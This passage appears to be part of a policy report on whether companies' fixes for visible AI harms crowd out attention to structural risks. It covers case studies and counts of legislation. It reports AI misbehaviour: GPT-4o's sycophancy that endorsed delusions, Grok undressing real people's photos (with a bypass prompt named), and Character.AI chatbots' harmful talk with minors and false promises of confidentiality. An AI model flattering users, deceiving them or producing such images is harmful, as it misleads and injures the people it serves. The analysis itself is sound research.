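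Anthropic researchers also worked on *Who's in Charge?*, the study of situational disempowerment, with two people who helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000, though even a low rate affects many people when there are so many users. The potential for disempowerment had also grown over time, and users tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly than others.

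Anthropic published that last finding even though it suggests that the market may not solve the problem, since a company that gave users what they liked might make it worse. The study partly fills the gap that Strauss and colleagues found, because it examines how people use a product after release.

On jobs, Anthropic has since February 2025 published its Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use Claude for. In October 2025 it published a list of possible policy responses to AI's effects on the economy, including a tax on AI use and a public fund that would own a share of AI companies. Anthropic did not endorse every idea on the list, but publishing it drew attention to remedies that a company could not provide by updating its products.

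Company leaders sometimes raise these subjects with powerful audiences too. In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists, bankers and lawmakers that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) describes the speech and reports that about 100 of the 335 pages in the company's share prospectus concern risks. Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks thoroughly, because investors can sue over those that a prospectus leaves out.

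Little of this work commits a company to anything. Anthropic can measure AI's effects on jobs for years without ever having to act on the results, whereas it has to apply safeguards if it gets a sufficiently dangerous result in biology. But the crowding-out claim is about attention, and work can keep a risk on the agenda without committing a company to act.

### Progress reports and arguments about regulation

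Most announcements of repairs simply report progress, and a company that makes one is not necessarily arguing that it should regulate itself. For example, when OpenAI publicised ChatGPT's refusal to help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, it was reporting what its product had done. Readers might conclude on their own that the present arrangement works.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives by recklessly continuing to develop advanced AI. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. Tests and safeguards are relevant to Coxon's concern, but they do not settle whether anyone should be able to make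 the company stop.

Companies have also argued explicitly for voluntary arrangements, though often for reasons unrelated to fixing harms. In a March 2025 submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector", with relief from state laws. Its main reason was competition with China. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Two years earlier, he had told senators that the government should license powerful models.

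The strength of the argument about China does not depend on whether companies have fixed their chatbots. If that argument is what persuades legislators, successful repairs may affect AI laws less than critics think. Repairs could still make the argument easier to accept, because a country is more likely to risk light regulation when the products seem safe.

The most developed case for self-governance is Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that if one company succeeds while building AI carefully, its competitors will have to match its safety practices. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In October 2026 chief executive Dario Amodei used the same idea to defend Anthropic against Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation. Calvin was asking why anyone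 should trust Anthropic after it had secretly circulated draft legislation to lawmakers.

There is some evidence for such a race. In 2024, Google DeepMind became the third major developer to adopt a safety framework, and others followed. The evidence against it concerns the promises that are hardest to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. In some cases, whether a company would pause now depends on what its competitors do.

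A company that sets a condition of that kind admits that competition limits what it can do alone. A binding rule would remove the problem by applying to every company, so a weakened pledge is in one sense an argument for regulation.

Anthropic has used its voluntary practices to argue for a law. In September 2025 it endorsed the bill that became California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The company said it and others already followed similar practices, and warned that without a law, competition might lead them to cut back. This is close to what Denicolò's model predicts. However, the law mostly deals with risks that companies had already begun to test for, and contains little about structural ones.

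The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary, but also advises it to align its policy positions with its stated commitment to safety. A general call for regulation does little to constrain a company that opposes the particular bills legislators write.

Talking about danger does not always reassure people. In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic warned that its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A year earlier David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state regulation, according to 404 Media. If that is even partly true, Anthropic's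 communications increased the demand for regulation.

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) responded to a political attack by stressing common ground with the administration. The statement pointed to a measured product improvement, citing studies in which Claude showed less political bias than most rival models, but it still supported a law setting a national transparency standard for AI companies. It could reassure some readers while persuading others that rules were needed.

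### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that AI companies signed in September 2026, comes closer than any company document to presenting self-governance as national policy. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

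The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the White House published a set that it had agreed with the companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
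- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Outside auditors could be an improvement, since voluntary programmes that work often include impartial checks. But the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits, and the standards are internal, so a company could set itself an easy standard and an auditor could truthfully report that it complied.

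All five commitments concern how a company controls its own models and supervises that work, and none concerns jobs, taxes or the power of the companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the signing, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Such confidence is the second link in the crowding-out claim, and Zuckerberg presented it as a goal. It would not be a reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment, however.

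Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord also resembles the modest, industry-wide programmes in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. But participants in those experiments read a short neutral description, while Americans heard about the Accord from a president many of them distrust, after two weeks of alarming news.

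Voluntary commitments do not always replace government action. In September 2023, when eight more companies joined an earlier set of commitments, the White House (2023) called the commitments an "important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order. The order President Biden issued the next month was broader than the companies' commitments, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

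Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering giving the Accord legal force, so the Accord could also lead to regulation. A law with the same contents would make the audits compulsory but still leave out structural risks. In that case, the voluntary agreement would have influenced what the regulation covered.

### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

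The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the signatories as a rare coalition. They include safety researchers, critics of present harms and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Metzinger, who had complained of ethics washing in Europe, signed, as did Huw Price, who had argued against dismissing extreme risks. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the organisers pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. They also said it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

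The statement is much like the crowding-out claim, but it concerns a company's reputation instead of a particular fix. A reputation may be the greater concern because it applies to every subject. Participants in the carbon tax experiments treated energy and pensions as separate subjects. People who see Anthropic as "the safe company" may not make such distinctions, and may trust it on the concentration of power because they have heard that Claude refuses to help with weapons.

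The signatories give reasons to distrust Anthropic but no evidence that its branding has made anyone less concerned. Their own reaction suggests that well-informed people can distinguish safer products from a safer distribution of power. Most people follow the subject less closely, so they may react differently.

Anthropic answered its critics in the safety movement by appealing to a "race to the top". Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and humans at the centre. The spokesperson was replying to safety critics in general and did not say who should be able to restrain a company that wins such a race.

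Other critics think Anthropic worries too much about the distant future. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says its policies have always focused on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors and the use of Claude for fraud. Khlaaf and the signatories agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety exceeds its record, but they disagree about which risks it has neglected. Khlaaf thinks the company has not yet done enough about the salient harms, whose repair is supposed to distract people from structural risks.

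## Four AI failures and what followed their repair

A company's documents show what it wants people to conclude from a repair. Cases where a product failed publicly and its maker then changed it also show what officials and campaigners did next. Four such cases involve error rates in facial recognition, a flattering version of ChatGPT, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and companion chatbots used by children.

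### Error rates in facial recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing sets of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built a more balanced set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

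Microsoft's product had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but the rate was 0% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. IBM's error rates for the same two groups were 0.3% and 34.7%. The pattern was similar among South African members alone, whose portraits were of comparable quality, so poor photographs could not fully explain the differences.

The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public learned which products had done badly. IBM released a new version within 66 days, and the other two companies took about six months. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up study published in 2019, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

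| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so they may have improved too. But in 2018 they were still about as inaccurate as the other three companies had been before their repairs, which suggests that naming companies publicly made a difference. IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, much lower than the auditors found. The company had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

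The improvement was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's software treated groups most equally when guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly tested it. The paper suggests that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors examine. Police mostly want to identify people, a different task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Some of these wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

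The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security technology, cited improved accuracy to argue against bans. Its *Face Facts* (2020) warned of the dangers of a "blanket ban" and said the software NIST tested had become over 20 times better at searching a database since 2014. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) added that the most accurate identification algorithms showed "undetectable" differences between groups. That June, the association again cited better accuracy while opposing proposed legislation, according to Security Today's *Security Industry Association Strongly Opposes the Facial Recognition* (2020).

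The association's account was selective but not false, because the same NIST report contained both large and undetectable differences. A police force that bought one of the best products could reasonably rely on the good results, while one that bought an average product had reason to worry. But even perfect accuracy would not have satisfied people who objected to being identified in the street at all.

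Research on facial recognition errors had helped campaigners win bans. In its 2019 ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors wrote that facial recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance Technology in Boston* (2021) lists lower accuracy for African American and Asian American faces among its reasons.

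Before Boston's vote in June 2020, Ricardo Arroyo, a councillor and co-sponsor of the ban on facial recognition, called the technology's racial bias dangerous. GBH's *Boston lawmakers vote to ban use of facial recognition technology* (2020) reports that he also feared surveillance would discourage people from protesting. An accuracy problem thus gave councillors an occasion to discuss police power, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

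GBH's report on the vote repeated that error rates were as high as 35%, a figure that was by then three years out of date for the products Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. Microsoft had almost eliminated its errors on that test, and IBM had halved its own. The failure had apparently become better known than the repair, which could not reassure people who had not heard of it.

The companies went beyond repairs that month, during large protests against racism in policing. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. Microsoft had the most accurate product in the follow-up audit, so its decision can't have been only about accuracy. The pauses might have made a law seem less urgent, but Microsoft's condition put pressure on Congress to pass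 one.

Some of the bans did not last. In April 2022 Virginia replaced its complete ban on local police use of facial recognition with rules for its use, according to the Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022). The Code of Virginia permits software that has a true positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST test and performs almost equally well across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

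Virginia made accuracy a condition for using a technology it had banned, which is the strongest evidence in the American record that better accuracy became an argument for wider surveillance. The condition is also weaker than it sounds, because a true-positive score measures how often the software recognises a person it should recognise, whereas a wrongful arrest can begin when it matches the wrong person. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* objected that the bill, unlike a Washington state law, did not stop police from identifying people for taking part in lawful activities.

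The change had causes besides accuracy. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reports that six lobbyists for the facial recognition company Clearview AI had helped drive the rewrite. In New Orleans, which also retreated from its restrictions, the police chief personally pushed for the reversal. Police and suppliers would have wanted these restrictions lifted whatever the error rates. Better test results gave them a respectable argument, but they might have succeeded without it.

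British police chiefs reversed a fix for biased facial recognition software because it made the software less useful. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes a system that compares a suspect's picture with over 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the confidence score required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

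The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear about the bias until late 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the government and the police. Officials can hardly be reassured by a repair or alarmed by its reversal if they haven't been told about either.

The UK government has since bought a replacement. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and says police forces can introduce it from 2027. About a year earlier, a spokesperson had said, more cautiously, that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", meaning any differences in the test were small enough to be due to chance.

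In the same announcement, the government mentioned an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans that scan passers-by with live facial recognition. The vans use a different algorithm that had already passed an independent test, so the expansion did not depend on the repair. But the government presented accuracy, wider use and new safeguards as parts of one policy.

Those safeguards go beyond accuracy to include a planned independent watchdog and a law that would let police use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) explains that these plans followed a public consultation. According to the government, the responses showed a need for stronger limits on how widely police use facial recognition. Concern about surveillance had therefore persisted despite the promise of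 an unbiased algorithm, but it was not strong enough to stop the expansion.

Research can also leave out the larger question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 and argues that rules on how people use the software matter as much as improving it. It explicitly excludes mass surveillance. That limit is reasonable for one report, but if many reports on facial recognition share it, the debate will look much as Powles and Nissenbaum feared when they called bias research a diversion.

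The industry association, Virginia and the British government did use accuracy as an argument for surveillance, but this does not show that work on bias increased surveillance. Without the audits, the software would have been less accurate for longer, but campaigners in San Francisco and Boston would also have lacked one of their best arguments for a ban.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Researchers call this tendency to seek approval "sycophancy". Within days, OpenAI returned users to an earlier version, as it announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

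In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its usual tests and that the small number of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It promised to add sycophancy tests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) drew the main lesson that companies should test for behaviour problems as they would for any safety risk.

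Withdrawing the update completely fixed the immediate fault, since nobody could use that version any more. OpenAI's response to the cause is harder to judge. The company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. That may discourage the crudest flattery, but people can be satisfied for a long time with an assistant that misleads them. The user ratings in *Who's in Charge?* point to the same problem.

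Concern about dependence on chatbots grew after the repair. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* used the episode to identify areas that might need more oversight, prompted by a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling." In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had fostered his dependence on it. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so withdrawing that update could not have removed the fault they alleged.

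That same month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some of the protesters were attached to the old model's personality. The protest showed users' dependence more clearly than the April withdrawal had, because this time the company was taking away something people wanted.

OpenAI presented the episode as a mistake it had learned from and did not use the withdrawal to argue against regulation. No binding rule resulted directly, although legislators working on companion chatbots soon faced similar complaints. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a quick repair ends discussion. But the discussion was mainly about psychological harm to individual users, who can be identified and can sue, and much less about what happens to a society in which a few companies supply the advice most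 people rely on.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes. A flood of such images followed, including some of minors, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The research group AI Forensics studied images connected with 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reports.

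Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026 and gave the company four days to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied on the fourth day, and on January 12 Ofcom opened a formal investigation under an existing law, the Online Safety Act. X said publicly that it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible (Bloomberg, *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images*, 2026). Malaysia went further and restricted Grok across the country (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*, 2026).

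Elon Musk, who controls X, wrote that Grok refused illegal requests and that if "adversarial hacking" ever produced something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". He described the problem as an occasional fault caused by hostile users, although ordinary requests had been enough to cause it. On January 14, xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, said it had limited image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).

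The repair left large gaps. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) says the fix reportedly covered Grok's public replies on X but not the separate Grok assistant on the platform. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. The Media Leader adds that users had got around an earlier block on one kind of sexual image by asking for "doughnut glaze", and that Grok would still undress women in images on request.

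Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but said in the same statement that its formal investigation would continue. A regulator can welcome a repair without accepting it as a substitute for enforcement. Volunteers in the 33/50 pollution programme, by contrast, got lighter enforcement. The cases differ, though, because X acted only after an investigation had begun, and reporters could show within hours that its changes were incomplete. Ofcom also did not say in the statement whether the repair would lead to a smaller penalty.

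In addition to the investigation, the UK government said on January 12, two days before the repair, that it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. Parliament had passed the law the year before, so it was already written when the scandal broke.

Attention spread from Grok to deepfakes and "nudification" tools in general, including those of other companies, but these are closely related salient harms. The case also raised a question about power, because the same group of companies built the model, ran the network on which the images spread and decided when to restrict them. Ofcom, however, was investigating whether X had protected people from illegal content. Under the Online Safety Act, it had no reason to ask whether one owner should control both a major social network and an AI model, and even a perfect repair would not have changed that ownership.

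### Companion chatbots and children

Character.AI lets users create chatbots with distinct personalities and talk to ones made by others. Parents and lawmakers alleged that its chatbots had sexual conversations with minors and discussed self-harm with them (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued the company. Other families brought similar suits, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle several of the cases, including Garcia's.

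In the autumn of 2025, the company announced its largest repair, which was to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It called the steps "more conservative than our peers". California had adopted a law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier, and the day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to keep such products away from minors. The company may have hoped to head off stricter rules, but it also had lawsuits to settle and a reputation to protect.

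The restriction went much further than a patch because it removed the company's main activity for a whole group of customers. How well it worked depended on whether the company could tell who was under 18. A year later, state attorneys general still listed age checks among the problems a buyer would have to address, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later the attorneys general told the court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They reserved the right to object to a sale but had not yet done so. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that they wanted the court to decide how to protect minors before letting the company sell users' data. The restriction on young users had clearly not persuaded them that the company had solved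 its problems.

The restriction had stopped new conversations between minors and chatbots, but it did not address the old ones, which the company still had and planned to auction. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the opening deal was worth $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer. The only publicly named bidder had been formed a day before the company selected it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. By then, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, were opposing the terms.

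Some critics went beyond privacy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, pointed out that the company was also selling its models and training data, which it might have built from information it had no right to collect. In a test by consumer groups, one chatbot had posed as a therapist and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had made the models and training data.

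In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, but other users' data would move with the platform. The attorneys general may have helped win this protection for minors, the most sympathetic group, but a new company would still hold the conversations of adults who had confided in the same chatbots.

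Public debate therefore did move from a salient harm to a question of control, namely who may own and sell millions of intimate conversations. The bankruptcy started this shift, and the repair neither caused nor prevented it. The earlier scandal probably helped, because attorneys general in many states already knew the company and at least one, Kentucky's, had sued it. This let them respond within two days, as one would expect from Birkland's work on focusing events.

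### The four cases side by side

| | Facial recognition | GPT-4o | Grok | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Far more errors on darker-skinned women | Flattery and support for delusions | Sexualised images of real people | Harmful conversations with minors |
| What the repair achieved | Large gains on the tested task, less certain gains elsewhere | Removed the update, with less known about the cause | Limited image editing, with gaps the next day | Barred minors from open-ended chat, with doubts about age checks |
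| Who cited it, and for what | The industry, against bans; the UK government, alongside wider use | OpenAI, as a lesson learned | Ofcom, as welcome but not enough to end its investigation | The company, as stricter than its competitors' steps |
| Questions about power or dependence | Gained ground in the bans, then lost some in Virginia | Individual dependence gained ground | Little sign of a change | Control of private conversations gained ground after the bankruptcy |
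| Binding rules | City and state bans, some later replaced; a planned UK law | None directly | Enforcement of an existing UK law, and a new offence | State law on companion chatbots, before the main repair |

These histories can show that people cited a repair, or that officials kept working after one, but not how much attention a larger risk would have received without it. If X had refused to change Grok, Ofcom might have acted faster and Parliament might have looked into who owns the network, or neither might have done anything differently. There is no comparable company, country or year without the repair to check against. The selection is also biased against finding crowding out. All four cases are well documented because journalists, regulators or campaigners stayed interested. If a company fixes a fault within a day and everyone loses interest, few people will write about it, so the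 cases in which a repair did most to end a discussion may be the hardest to find.

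## What legislatures and regulators have taken up

Case histories are biased toward failures that somebody noticed. Researchers can reduce this bias by collecting everything a government publishes on AI over several years and counting which risks come up. These counts are a more direct measure than polls of how much of the government's agenda each risk takes up, but they are easy to misread.

### Shares and counts

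Suppose legislators introduce 100 AI bills in one year, 10 of them about structural risks, and 300 the next year, 15 of them about structural risks. The structural share falls from 10% to 5%, while the number of structural bills grows by half. A critic could cite the share as evidence of crowding out, and an industry lobbyist could cite the number as evidence of growing interest.

A subject's share of hearings is a useful measure of crowding out, because a committee with time for 12 hearings a year has to drop one subject to take up another. Its share of bills is less useful. Legislators can introduce almost any number of bills, so a smaller share may mean only that other subjects grew faster. If structural bills had kept their 10% share, there would have been 30 of them, but that doesn't mean other subjects displaced 15 structural bills. The extra bills on other subjects may have come from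 legislators who cared about a chatbot scandal and would otherwise have written nothing about AI.

AI policy has grown fast enough to make crowding out a real problem. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, a 440% increase on the year before, and enacted 14. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) count one state AI law in 2016 and over 131 by 2024.

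A proper test of crowding out would track a legislature's agenda items on structural risks for some months after a well-known fix. It would compare them with their earlier trend and with those of a legislature where few people had heard of the fix. Most content analyses published so far are snapshots, which can show that a subject is missing from the agenda but not that a fix removed it.

### Federal strategy before ChatGPT

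For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), political scientist Daniel Schiff read 63 documents that the US government had selected as its key AI strategy papers from 2016 to 2020. Schiff coded about 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph, for problems, proposed solutions and cited events.

Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, but it was the dominant theme in only 12, while innovation was dominant in 40. Many documents covered ethics in the introduction but included little about it in their solutions. Fairness and bias appeared in 41 documents and inequality or inclusion in 28. Very few recommended redistributive taxes or changes to the social safety net, the kind of remedy that gradual disempowerment might need.

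Schiff suggests several reasons. Officials prefer problems that seem to have a technical fix, and engineers can offer one for privacy or biased software. Proposals to redistribute wealth or power may go beyond what American policymakers will accept. Agencies also narrow broad goals to fit their usual work, so the road safety agency works on the safety of self-driving cars, not on inequality.

The preference for technical fixes resembles the crowding-out claim but works differently. Officials can choose a fixable problem because they can act on it, without feeling reassured about the others. Structural risks could then stay off the agenda even if every fix failed. Schiff presents these explanations as provisional, and no second person checked the coding.

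The documents also cast doubt on the idea that scandals drive policy. Nearly 96% of the events the documents cited concerned matters such as technical advances, military competition or business adoption. Only 10 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest, although the period included the Uber crash and the first audits of facial recognition. However, Schiff notes that executive agencies may be less inclined than legislators to discuss scandals.

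### The MIT mapping

In a more recent and much larger count, MIT researchers used a language model to sort government documents by the risks they address. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the collection's 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. These include bills that never passed as well as laws, orders and agency guidance. For each of 24 risks, the model classified every document as ignoring the risk, mentioning it briefly or setting out detailed measures against it.

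| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

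Power centralization appeared in 3% of the documents, and only one dealt with it in detail. About as many documents mentioned inequality as toxic content, but 45% of those mentioning toxic content set out detailed measures, compared with 19% of those mentioning inequality. Officials notice some diffuse risks but seem to find it harder to write rules about them.

Over a third of the documents mention competitive dynamics, another structural risk. Most cover it in no more than a few sentences, and some may only urge America to win the AI race. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the language model tends to mark a risk as covered when a text merely contains governance language. A note in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* advises against relying on the high score for "governance failure" because the model did not interpret the category well enough. The project had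 checked its models against human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

A larger limitation for this question is that the collection mostly leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, including much of competition, tax and labour law. An act of Congress that broke up dominant technology companies or moved taxes from wages to profits might do more about structural risks than any AI bill, but the count could miss it completely. Hung and colleagues therefore caution that thin coverage does not prove a lack of regulation.

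Experts seem more concerned about power centralization than federal officials are in what they write. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, it was one of the five risks whose estimated chance of causing a catastrophe stayed above 10% even if pragmatic measures were taken. But more than two thirds of the panellists who gave an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only 12 worked in government. The gap may partly reflect the different jobs researchers and officials do.

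A smaller exercise, Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), had similar results. Franklin scored 21 governance instruments on how well they covered 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments barely addressed economic and societal risks. Companies' own policies covered risks from the most advanced models best. These are one person's scores in a forum post, but they suggest that most risks, not only structural ones, lack enforceable rules.

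### What moves legislators

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America must lead it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted to pause AI development but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He also compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. A senator who doubts that a pause will happen may drop the question of who should control the pace of AI without feeling reassured. Such resignation can leave a structural risk as neglected as complacency does, but better chatbots would not have caused the neglect.

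Leach did not count how often each risk came up, and Leach's open scepticism about the companies' claims for AI may have affected the choice of quotations. The hearings also went beyond faulty products; one was about the future of journalism, with witnesses from publishers and broadcasters.

The crowding-out claim often assumes that legislators follow the public, so that reassuring the public also makes legislators less concerned. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether legislators do follow the public, using 4.9 million Twitter messages about AI from the public and 1,477 from members of Congress, posted from 2017 to 2019. More public discussion of AI predicted more discussion by Congress later. When Schiff separated the themes, this held only for discussion of AI's economic side, not for discussion of ethics.

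About 28% of tweets by members of Congress raised ethical issues, compared with 5% of the public's, so members hardly needed the public to prompt them. Fixing bias so that the public worries less about it might therefore have little effect on Congress, whereas public worry about jobs could matter more. But the economic theme in the study was about growth and innovation rather than worry about jobs, the data predate ChatGPT, and tweeting about an issue takes little effort.

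Campaigners may not need a specific incident to interest a legislator. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports a field experiment in which researchers and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the organisation. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, explain that the stories worked as well as the expert information. A good story about a town that lost its bargaining power could perhaps get a hearing for gradual disempowerment, though responding to an email takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

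### State committees and African governments

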